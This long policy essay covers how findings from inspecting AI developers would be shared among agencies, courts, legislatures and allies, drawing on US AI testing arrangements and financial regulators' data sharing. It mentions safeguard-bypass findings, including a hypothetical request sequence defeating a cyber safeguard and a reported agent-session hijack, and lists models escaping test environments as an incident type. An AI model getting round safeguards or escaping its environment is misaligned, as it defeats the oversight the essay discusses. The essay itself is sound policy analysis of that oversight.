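# Onward sharing of AI inspection findings with other agencies, legislatures, courts and allied governments

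## What AI inspectors would learn and who would want it

Governments oversee some industries through embedded inspectors, officials who work inside a company or have continuous access to it instead of visiting from time to time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors in offices at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, posts examiners permanently to banks it oversees. Several writers now want similar inspectors at the companies that build the most capable AI models.

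An inspection finding is anything an inspector records about a company, from raw evidence (logs, code, test transcripts) to a written conclusion. The agency whose inspectors gathered the finding, called the originating agency, is rarely the only body with a use for it. Another regulator, an intelligence service, a congressional committee, a judge or an allied government may also want it. Onward sharing means passing a finding from the originating agency to any of them. It can warn someone able to act, but it also adds people, computers and legal procedures through which the finding can leak.

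### Examiners with desks in the bank

Banking is the closest model. Bank supervisors can review internal documents, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before they reach the market and require changes, according to GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Bennett's essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which argues for treating AI developers the same way, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated full-time team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the teams spend most of their time reading them. Supervisors also meet regularly with people at the bank, from the board down to business specialists, and can ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision.

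Inspection depends on the legal right to demand almost any document and on long attention to a single firm. British regulators mostly do without a desk at the firm, and Bennett expects that AI supervisors could too, most of the time.

As of early December 2026, no government has announced inspectors of this kind at an AI developer. China may be a partial exception. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party embeds political officials across most of the industry there, though he does not describe what they see. The outsiders now working inside American developers come from private organizations. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from METR, Apollo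 Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Government testers do examine some models under voluntary agreements, but that is a narrower job than watching a company.

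A company that grants access by contract can withhold a lot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of its six weeks on site. OpenAI approves each member of the team, sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not pre-approved, and that a critic of the program pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships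 to deepen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no common standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it.

These contracts mostly settle onward sharing, because the company has a say in nearly everything that is disclosed outside it. If a government agency did the inspecting, statutes, subpoenas and the agency's own promises would determine who else saw the findings, and the company would be one of several parties with a say.

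### What the proposals would do with the findings

Leicht's essay *Send Them In* (September 2026) calls for permanent oversight of AI developers as institutions. At any given time, a few people would read the company's Slack, sit in its cafeteria, go through its logs and request conversations with executives. He wants private evaluators rather than government officials to do this. He argues that the government lacks the expertise, and that agencies are still fighting over who runs AI policy, so a team built inside one of them could lose its purpose when another wins. He adds that evaluators already get on with the companies' safety staff, and that embedding government officials directly would be too intrusive.

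The findings would go to whoever in government asks. Leicht imagines the White House calling a company and telling it to get a readout from its embedded auditor, and he wants auditors to have the phone number of an official who can intervene in an emergency. He sets out no confidentiality rules. The closest he comes is suggesting written understandings with the relevant departments and closer cooperation on security. This gap follows from the feature he likes best, which is that evaluators can serve whichever department ends up in charge. The company therefore can't know in advance whether the Treasury, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department or the White House will read the findings.

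Whole-Lab Inspection goes much further. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's AI companies to verify a joint slowdown. The inspectors would have broad physical access, plus read-only access to corporate messages, work logs, code repositories and data on computer use. Each government would receive findings about its rival's companies from the first day. The paper accepts that trade secrets would leak but argues that little would change, since employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on Slack, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break in.

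That argument is weaker than it looks. Stolen secrets arrive late and in pieces, whereas an inspector with read-only access to the whole code repository gets a current and complete set. Developers also don't behave as though their rivals already knew everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The loss of secrecy would therefore not be negligible, though the plan might still be worth it if the alternative were an unchecked race, as its proponents believe.

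Bennett's dedicated continuous supervision is closest to the bank model. A public regulator would receive the findings and use them itself, with wide discretion to investigate further and to enforce. Supervisors would want any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or should: records of a model's reasoning, logs of its outputs, versions of the model without the usual refusals, and sometimes the training data. Bennett protects secrets mainly by restricting what supervisors collect and how. Customer data would stay anonymous, training algorithms would be out of scope because they are commercially sensitive and unlikely to interest a supervisor, and the deepest examinations of a model would take place at the company's offices for security.

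A fourth plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), deals with publication directly. The government would examine developers and receive confidential filings, including quarterly ones on the automation of AI research, and the public would get an annual aggregate report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for private auditors, with full reports going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and redacted ones to everyone else. Both schemes separate the first recipients from the general public, but it is harder to decide what readers in between, such as other agencies, legislatures, courts and allied governments, should see.

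### Five classes of information

How much a leak matters depends on what leaks. Inspectors would see at least five kinds of material, and a rival company, a criminal and a foreign state would value them differently.

The first category is model weights and code. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. A rival would get a finished product without paying to train it. A criminal would get a model that nobody monitors, with no account to ban, and could train away its refusals. A state would get both advantages and has the computers to exploit them at scale. An inspector seldom needs a copy, however. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let OpenAI's assessors work with saved versions of models and with source code, but for its pilot Transluce will use devices and infrastructure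 that OpenAI provides on site. If government inspectors worked the same way, weights would never enter an agency's files and onward sharing could not spread them, so the danger would lie in the inspector's own access.

Training methods are different because a person can remember them. They include the choice of data, the design of rewards, the amount of computing used at each stage and the experiments that failed. A competitor gains most from these methods, and a foreign state can pass them to its own companies. Few criminals have the computing power to use them. Bennett hopes that supervisors could avoid examining training algorithms, and for many questions they could. But METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that they could not for every question. Much of the best evidence on whether AI is accelerating its own development was material that would help a competitor.

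Inspectors would also learn about weaknesses in safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously, such as trained refusals, a second model that screens requests, or a system for banning accounts. These findings are the most useful kind for a criminal, who could use a working attack without a supercomputer. A foreign state could use the same attack quietly. A rival developer would gain little except a sales argument, but it may have a legitimate reason to ask, because the attack may also work on its own model.

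Official testers have already held material of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, received prototypes of safeguards, model versions with certain guardrails removed and the reasoning of the company's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off its account bans for the testers, who produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI noted that real attackers would not have had the same help, so an inspector's file can contain attacks that an outsider would need far longer to find. But such attacks may not stay useful for long. When the US testing center CAISI found a way to take over computer sessions run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, an attack that worked about half the time, the company fixed the flaws within one business day. Other weaknesses needed further training of the screening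 models.

Security arrangements include who can reach the weights, how the company divides its networks, and what its alarms detect and miss. *Whole-Lab Inspection* proposes giving inspectors the view of a chief information security officer without the powers of an operator. If what they learned leaked, it would show attackers how to get in. State hackers would benefit most and might well go on to steal the weights and training methods. Criminals could use the information for extortion, while a law-abiding competitor would have little use for it. The inspecting body also needs its own defenses. METR (2026), in *Update on Security at METR*, reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and that in May it saw attackers systematically probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers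 reached no sensitive information and treated both incidents as near-misses.

The last class is incidents and misconduct, such as a model that broke out of its test environment, a skipped safety check, or a manager who overruled a warning. A competitor could use such a record to win over customers and staff, and a foreign intelligence service could put pressure on the people named in it. A criminal would gain little unless the record explained how the failure happened. The public has its strongest claim to know about this class, but this is also where confidentiality most easily shelters the company itself. The information is sensitive enough that Apollo Research's assessors at OpenAI cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may explain publicly how the limits on their work affect their conclusions, a right that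 Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential.

### One defeated safeguard, many readers

Suppose a government inspector at an AI developer finds a sequence of requests that gets past a safeguard on an unreleased model. The safeguard is meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, and the company has no fix yet. The inspector's file contains the exact requests, transcripts of the model's answers, a technical explanation of why the screening fails, notes from a conversation with an engineer who had known about the gap for weeks, and a one-page conclusion that the safeguard is inadequate. Under terms like Transluce's, a private assessor could take all this to the board's committee but could not publish it while the model stayed internal. Others would soon ask the government inspector's agency for these findings.

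A bank regulator or an energy department would want to warn the firms it oversees so that they can protect their systems before the model goes on sale. A consumer protection agency might be checking the company's public claims about safety. Intelligence services would want to look for signs that a foreign government had found the same gap in the safeguard, and they might also want to use the gap themselves.

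Legislators would want to know whether the inspectors are doing their job and whether the law needs to change. They have reason to want the file as well as the company's account of it. Leicht complains that when lawmakers write to AI companies, the companies' own employees soon disavow the answers. If a victim of a later attack sued, a court might need the engineer's admission as evidence of what the company knew and when. Members of the public, who bear the risk, could decide whether to use the product. Foreign partners, including the British testing institute, would expect the same model to reach their own citizens and could check whether the fix works.

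Requests can also come informally from higher in the government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff of the US testing center, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

Almost none of these readers need the whole file. The bank regulator only needs to know what the model will help with and when the company expects a fix. The British testers need the exact requests but not the engineer's name, while the court may need the name but not the requests. Governments have a few standard terms for these distinctions.

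Under the need-to-know rule, a person sees information only if a specific duty requires it, whatever that person's rank or security clearance. A minister or committee chair who has to judge only whether the agency acted in time would therefore not see the attack itself. Agencies can apply the rule with a compartment, a defined body of information open only to a named list of people. The requests and transcripts could form one compartment, and the conclusion could be shared separately. Brundage and colleagues suggest a private-sector counterpart, in which only part of an audit team sees certain material, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement.

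Under originator control, also called the third-party rule, a recipient may not pass information on without the originating agency's consent, so the bank regulator would need that consent before forwarding the finding to its counterpart in London. Authorities often write such conditions into a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what they share and how they protect it. The memorandum is usually not legally binding even on those who sign it, and it does not bind a congressional committee with a subpoena, which is not a party to it.

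## US government testing of frontier models and where the results go

The US government has tested unreleased AI models under memoranda of this kind since 2024. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reason, that regulation had too long passed "under the guise of national security". By November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had by then ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super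 Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

The center's testers see only what companies volunteer to show them, but their results are the closest thing the US government has to inspection findings on AI. The group of people who read those results changed a great deal in two years.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each memorandum gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. Findings would mostly go back to the company that built the model. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with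 its British counterpart.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers could measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Those results are more sensitive than a review of the finished product because they describe the capabilities a thief would gain by stealing the model.

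According to the announcement, developers would use the results to improve their products, and the government would use them to gain a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of the international competition. For the second purpose, the results also go to people who have no part in fixing the model, many of them through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce of experts from several agencies, convened by CAISI. Evaluators from across the government may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

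An evaluator on loan from another department may know a test result before CAISI has written it down, so findings can be shared without anyone forwarding a document. Originator control was designed for documents that pass between agencies, and it is much less effective at restricting what someone learned by taking part in the testing. CAISI controls this kind of sharing mainly by choosing who takes part.

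The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Only people with clearances can read the results of those tests, which may exclude some of the engineers who would have to fix the model.

A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take the announcement down shortly after posting it, while the White House worked out its executive order on AI (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

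### Section 3 of the executive order, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a new testing process: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI.

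Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The officials must share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers, CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War, but isn't required to consult Commerce.

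The sentence could refer to either of two determinations. The law firms Wilson Sonsini and Ropes & Gray both take it to mean the decision that a particular model is covered. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), takes it to mean the decision about when sharing an assessment is appropriate. On Budd's reading, the head of an intelligence agency controls whether a company learns the results of a test on its own model.

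Even on the narrower reading, developers may learn little. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for a response, and that a company can hardly contest a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

**Clause (b)** describes a voluntary framework with three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered.

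Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners". If a company gives a few banks or hospitals early access, the period ends when they get the model, not at public release, as press accounts often suggest. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, praised the change because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period also leaves less time to act on a finding, which matters most for weaknesses that require retraining.

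The access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk here means the risk that government employees might steal or leak. Restrictions on use would govern what officials may do with a model besides testing it. These restrictions may matter most because the NSA is involved.

This list of headings is fairly complete, but the requirements apply to access to the model. The only wording in the order that covers the resulting assessments is "as appropriate" in clause (a). The recipient is "the Federal Government", with no agency specified. Section 5 contains the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law or a contract.

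Third, developers and the government jointly choose which trusted partners get early access. Ropes & Gray expects this to matter commercially, because some companies could get the most capable models before their competitors.

Clause (c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. It does not address export controls, and Wilson Sonsini judged that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. That same month, the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model on security grounds, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the decision as export controls that the Commerce Department formally imposed. CAISI is part of the same department and seems to have tested the model days earlier.

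*Transformer* concluded that those tests had little influence on the outcome, so this is weak evidence that a voluntary finding was used against the company that allowed the testing. Still, a developer deciding what to show CAISI now has to consider that the department can also take its product off the market.

### The NSA as first recipient

Under Section 3, the NSA helps build the test and its director rules on the result, so the agency has the finding from the start. Everyone else, including the civilian testers at Commerce, may have to ask for it. This differs from the cases people usually worry about, in which a civilian inspector makes a finding and somebody then has to decide whether an intelligence agency may see it.

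There is a decent argument for starting with the NSA. It would surely want to know about any model that can break into well-defended computers, and if it is going to receive the finding anyway, testing there first saves a transfer. It has cleared staff and secure networks, and it knows a lot about how capable states attack. CAISI, by contrast, had about $15 million this year, according to Transformer, and its British counterpart has more than three times its staff.

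The drawbacks are less visible. One is that findings start out classified. A civilian tester writes a report and then looks for passages to withhold, but a classified finding stays secret until someone with authority releases it, and that person will usually get more blame for a leak than for keeping the finding secret. Another is that the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so a way around a model's safeguards could be useful to it until someone fixes the gap. The restrictions on use might forbid the NSA from exploiting it, but the order leaves their content to the framework.

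Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise national security concerns in a foreign developer's home country. A British or French company could plausibly accept a test by a standards laboratory but refuse the same test by the NSA.

The order does provide for some information sharing. Section 2 has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to find and validate software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software rather than findings about AI developers, but its records carry a similar risk because litigants might later subpoena them, as Ropes & Gray notes.

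### The halt to publication

A week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing and working with other agencies.

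Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort".

Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, on June 26. He accepted much of the security argument, agreeing that the NSA's expertise is critical, that adversaries might steal the technology, and that state hackers could poison training data or plant malicious prompts. But he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show how the company's models compared with American ones and to warn businesses about security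 flaws in DeepSeek's models.

These examples make the halt harder to defend. An American company that gives CAISI access to an unreleased model risks exposing trade secrets and may have been promised confidentiality. DeepSeek has no such promise, and anyone can examine its open models. CAISI could leave out of its reports any details that might help criminals.

Representative Ro Khanna took up the Chinese models in a letter to Lutnick on August 13, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cited reports that it had stopped publishing that material. He put four questions to Lutnick, with answers due by September 1:

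- What justified the removal of two CAISI directors, the disappearance of the testing agreements from its website and the block on its reports?
- How would the department respond to security problems with Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI?
- How would it measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

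The letter also shows that the halt was only partial. Khanna quotes a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, made jointly with the British institute and posted on NIST's website in July. It found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Businesses can use that finding when choosing a model, even though it gives attackers very little information.

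Developers also publish test findings themselves, though few from CAISI. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. It took this as a sign that the British institute had been better at the work, but CAISI may have found things that the companies could not or did not publish.

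In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to House committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In these briefings, the companies were describing themselves.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are essentially working from memory, according to a September *Scoop* from Axios (2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on September 10.

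The framework's contents are known only through people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, August 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who accesses them. Access would be limited for "employees", a word that Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took to mean the developer's own staff. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release.

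Secure storage and access logs are sensible protections, and the logs make it possible to trace a leak of the model. But they don't record who heard about the results. Officials from several parts of the administration will be involved in the review, and in September Axios' sources still listed who has access to the models and who reviews them among the open questions. A company can't judge whether everyone who reads the results needs to know them if it can't tell who those readers are.

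It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

### Informal reports to the White House

By November CAISSI had no permanent head. The White House had removed one director in April after four days, his successor had resigned in July, and NIST's director was filling in. That month the Associated Press, relying on two former officials, reported the White House office's request for informal reports. According to the AP's story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The White House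 did not respond to specific questions about the request.

Sharing findings informally makes it harder to keep them confidential. When one agency sends another a file, the sender can mark it, attach conditions and keep a record. A conversation leaves no record unless somebody writes a note, so if a finding later reached a competitor or a newspaper, investigators would struggle to establish who had known it. The evidence for the arrangement comes from two anonymous accounts. Neither describes what staff have passed on, so there is no evidence so far of a leak or an altered result.

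### How much needs to be secret

The case for keeping results secret is strongest for raw evidence, because transcripts of a successful attack, or a description of what a model does without its safeguards, could immediately help a criminal. Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents developers from training a model to pass its questions or tuning it to score just under the threshold. A foreign intelligence service might use even a bare score to decide which company to steal from. Because participation is voluntary, companies may also be more open with testers who publish less.

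Critics with very different views object to the extent of the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a post that Nolan quotes, called the framework the rulebook for protecting the public and wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdens on industry, called the framework a de facto licensing regime made behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from the companies that took part.

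These critics have the stronger argument about the rules. Publishing who may read a finding, on what conditions and with what penalties would barely help an attacker, and it would let companies check whether the protections in clause (b) are meaningful. The arguments about publishing results are more evenly balanced. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that a short public conclusion is often safe, although for an unreleased American model even the conclusion may have to wait until the problem is fixed.

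Classified tests can also be wrong without anyone noticing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess because their contracts restrict outside work. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. More people would see the findings under this plan, but all of them would work in secure facilities under government contract. The wider sharing seems reasonable in exchange for a second opinion on tests that nobody else can repeat.

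## Data sharing among US financial regulators after the 2008 crisis

The rules for sharing AI test results are new and mostly unpublished. US financial regulators, by contrast, have pooled confidential company data under a statute since 2010, and auditors have repeatedly checked how well the pooling works.

### Why Congress created the council

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, each regulator oversaw its own kind of company, and none was responsible for risks that passed from one kind to another. *Financial Stability* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of house prices. When prices fell, securities that banks had made from mortgages carried the losses across the whole financial system. Some experts had expected a fall in prices to remain a regional problem because those securities spread the losses among many investors.

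The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created two bodies to look for such risks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings the heads of the federal regulators together under the Treasury secretary, along with state officials and an insurance expert. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), inside the Treasury, collects and analyzes data for the council's members. Supporters hoped the council would make regulators look beyond their usual remits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). But Congress left the existing regulators and most of their powers in place, so the council depends on agencies it can't command. TRAINS, the taskforce that brings several agencies into AI testing, has a similar purpose but no such statute.

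### How data moves

Under *Council authority* in the U.S. Code, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can ask its member agencies and the Office of Financial Research for any information it needs. They may supply it "notwithstanding any other provision of law", including secrecy laws. But the clause only permits sharing, so a regulator can still decline to hand over a finding.

The OFR can also demand reports from companies, but it must first coordinate with the company's regulator and, whenever possible, rely on data the regulator already has. If it needs more, its director can issue a subpoena after finding in writing that the office requires the data and has coordinated with the regulator. A federal court can enforce the subpoena and punish refusal as contempt. The duty to use existing data first saves companies from answering the same question several times, but it also means that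 information a company gave one regulator for one purpose will routinely reach others.

*Purpose and duties of the Office* in the U.S. Code requires anyone who receives data from the OFR to keep it at least as secure as the OFR does, and forbids them to pass it on without the council's permission. This resembles originator control, except that the council gives the consent, so it could in principle overrule a regulator about data that the regulator's own examiners gathered. The OFR makes data available to member agencies "as necessary to support their regulatory responsibilities", which is a need-to-know rule applied to whole agencies.

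Dodd-Frank also preserves legal privilege when nonpublic data is submitted to the council or the OFR. Privilege is the right to keep certain communications, such as a lawyer's advice, out of court, and its holder normally loses it by showing them to an outsider. Without this protection, a regulator that sent the council its lawyers' analysis of a bank might later have to give it to someone suing the bank. Older banking statutes protect privilege when federal bank regulators share with other federal agencies and when a bank gives privileged documents to its supervisor.

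AI developers have no comparable assurance. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government loses the privilege against everyone. Executive Order 14409, which set up the new AI testing process, does not address this issue. A developer's lawyers therefore have a good reason to withhold their analysis of an incident from government testers, even if the company would like to share it.

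Dodd-Frank also restricts where OFR staff can work next. *Office of Financial Research established* in the U.S. Code covers anyone who has seen transaction data (the terms of companies' contracts), position data (what they hold and with whom) or other confidential business information. For one year after last having access, that person may not work for or advise a financial company, including one that doesn't report to the OFR. The Treasury can shorten the ban for people whose access was limited. A year is probably long enough for most trading positions to become outdated. Many attacks on an AI model's safeguards would also stop working within that time, but a good training method might still be useful to a rival.

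Protection from public requests is less certain. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, still applies to data submitted to the council, as do its exemptions. Elsewhere in Dodd-Frank, Congress exempted supervisory material on payment and clearing systems from FOIA outright. The law review article *Transparency and Confidentiality* (2014) argued that Dodd-Frank had created an "intolerable level of uncertainty" about what would stay confidential, which could make companies reluctant to volunteer data.

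### What the auditors found

Officials remained nervous about sharing information even though the law permitted it. In April 2011 the council's members signed a memorandum of understanding on nonpublic information. Treasury officials and council staff told GAO that they needed it partly to reassure employees, who could face severe penalties for sharing some supervisory information without an agreement.

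The memorandum covers spoken information as well as documents and presumes that all of it is confidential, but it relies on each agency's own controls. In June 2012 the inspectors general of the financial agencies reported that the agencies marked and handled nonpublic information differently, so a recipient might protect a document less carefully than its sender had. Their report, CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Controls over Non-public Information*, calls this a risk to both sides. The inspectors general compared the agencies' controls but did not test whether they were effective. They also urged the Oversight Council to consider a plan for exchanging information quickly and safely in a crisis.

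A leak at that stage would have revealed little, because most of the nonpublic information regulators had exchanged concerned rulemaking, meetings and other routine business. In September 2012 GAO recommended that the council collect and share a common set of risk indicators. Two years later, GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014) reported that more work was needed.

GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) found that the OFR and the Federal Reserve were building similar systems to monitor risk without collaborating effectively. The council's Systemic Risk Committee still relied on its participants' expert views to spot new threats and was not fully informed by either system. GAO recommended that the OFR share its monitoring results with the committee, including confidential supervisory information where relevant. The OFR and the Federal Reserve gave presentations in 2017, began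 meeting twice a year and agreed on goals in April 2018, almost eight years after Dodd-Frank passed. GAO closed the recommendations as implemented.

Sharing information doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) noted that the council's recommendations are not binding and that the council had no process for regularly reviewing its effectiveness. The council had made recommendations in its annual reports about interest rate risk, which contributed to the bank failures of March 2023. An AI finding shared with a dozen agencies could likewise go unaddressed if none of them had the power to make the developer fix the problem.

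### Hedge funds' confidential filings

Since 2011, certain investment advisers have used Form PF to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) information about the hedge funds and other private funds they advise. The public has no access to the filings, which contain confidential information that rivals would value.

Congress mainly wanted the data for the council's work on systemic risk, but Dodd-Frank also allowed the SEC from the start to use the filings in its own work. By 2015, SEC staff were using them for examinations, investigations and investor protection, according to an SEC report (2015). An adviser's filing could therefore help the government understand the financial system and also serve as evidence against the adviser.

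The list of recipients also grew. The SEC (2017) reported making the data available to the council through the OFR, under agreements about appropriate use and confidentiality. The SEC (2019) also named the Federal Reserve Board as a recipient. SEC staff also use the data, subject to security protections, when coordinating with other federal regulators and international organizations. Dodd-Frank requires any federal agency that receives the filings from the SEC to keep them as confidential as the SEC must. The OFR publishes aggregate measures in its *Hedge Fund Monitor*, so outsiders can follow the industry without seeing any fund's filing.

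The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures and other derivatives, keep changing Form PF. Their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2024) expanded what advisers report, to help the Financial Stability Oversight Council and to make the data more useful to the two commissions. In 2026 they proposed raising the size at which advisers must file. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Supports Form PF Proposal to Raise Filing Thresholds, Recommends Tailored Improvements* argues that regulators would still see the vast majority of private fund assets.

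Form PF is a useful model for AI because companies can read the permitted uses of their data in the law before they file. An AI inspection law could likewise state that the Treasury may use a finding to warn banks, and that prosecutors may use it if the company lied to inspectors. Developers might dislike the second use, but they would know about it in advance.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The OFR shrank from 196 employees when President Trump's second term began to about 100 by March 2026, when it announced layoffs to reach a target of 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Congressional Republicans had tried to all but eliminate the office in the 2025 budget bill, arguing that the council could do its own research. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the bill could not include the provision. Fees on large financial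 companies pay for the office, so closing it would not have reduced the deficit.

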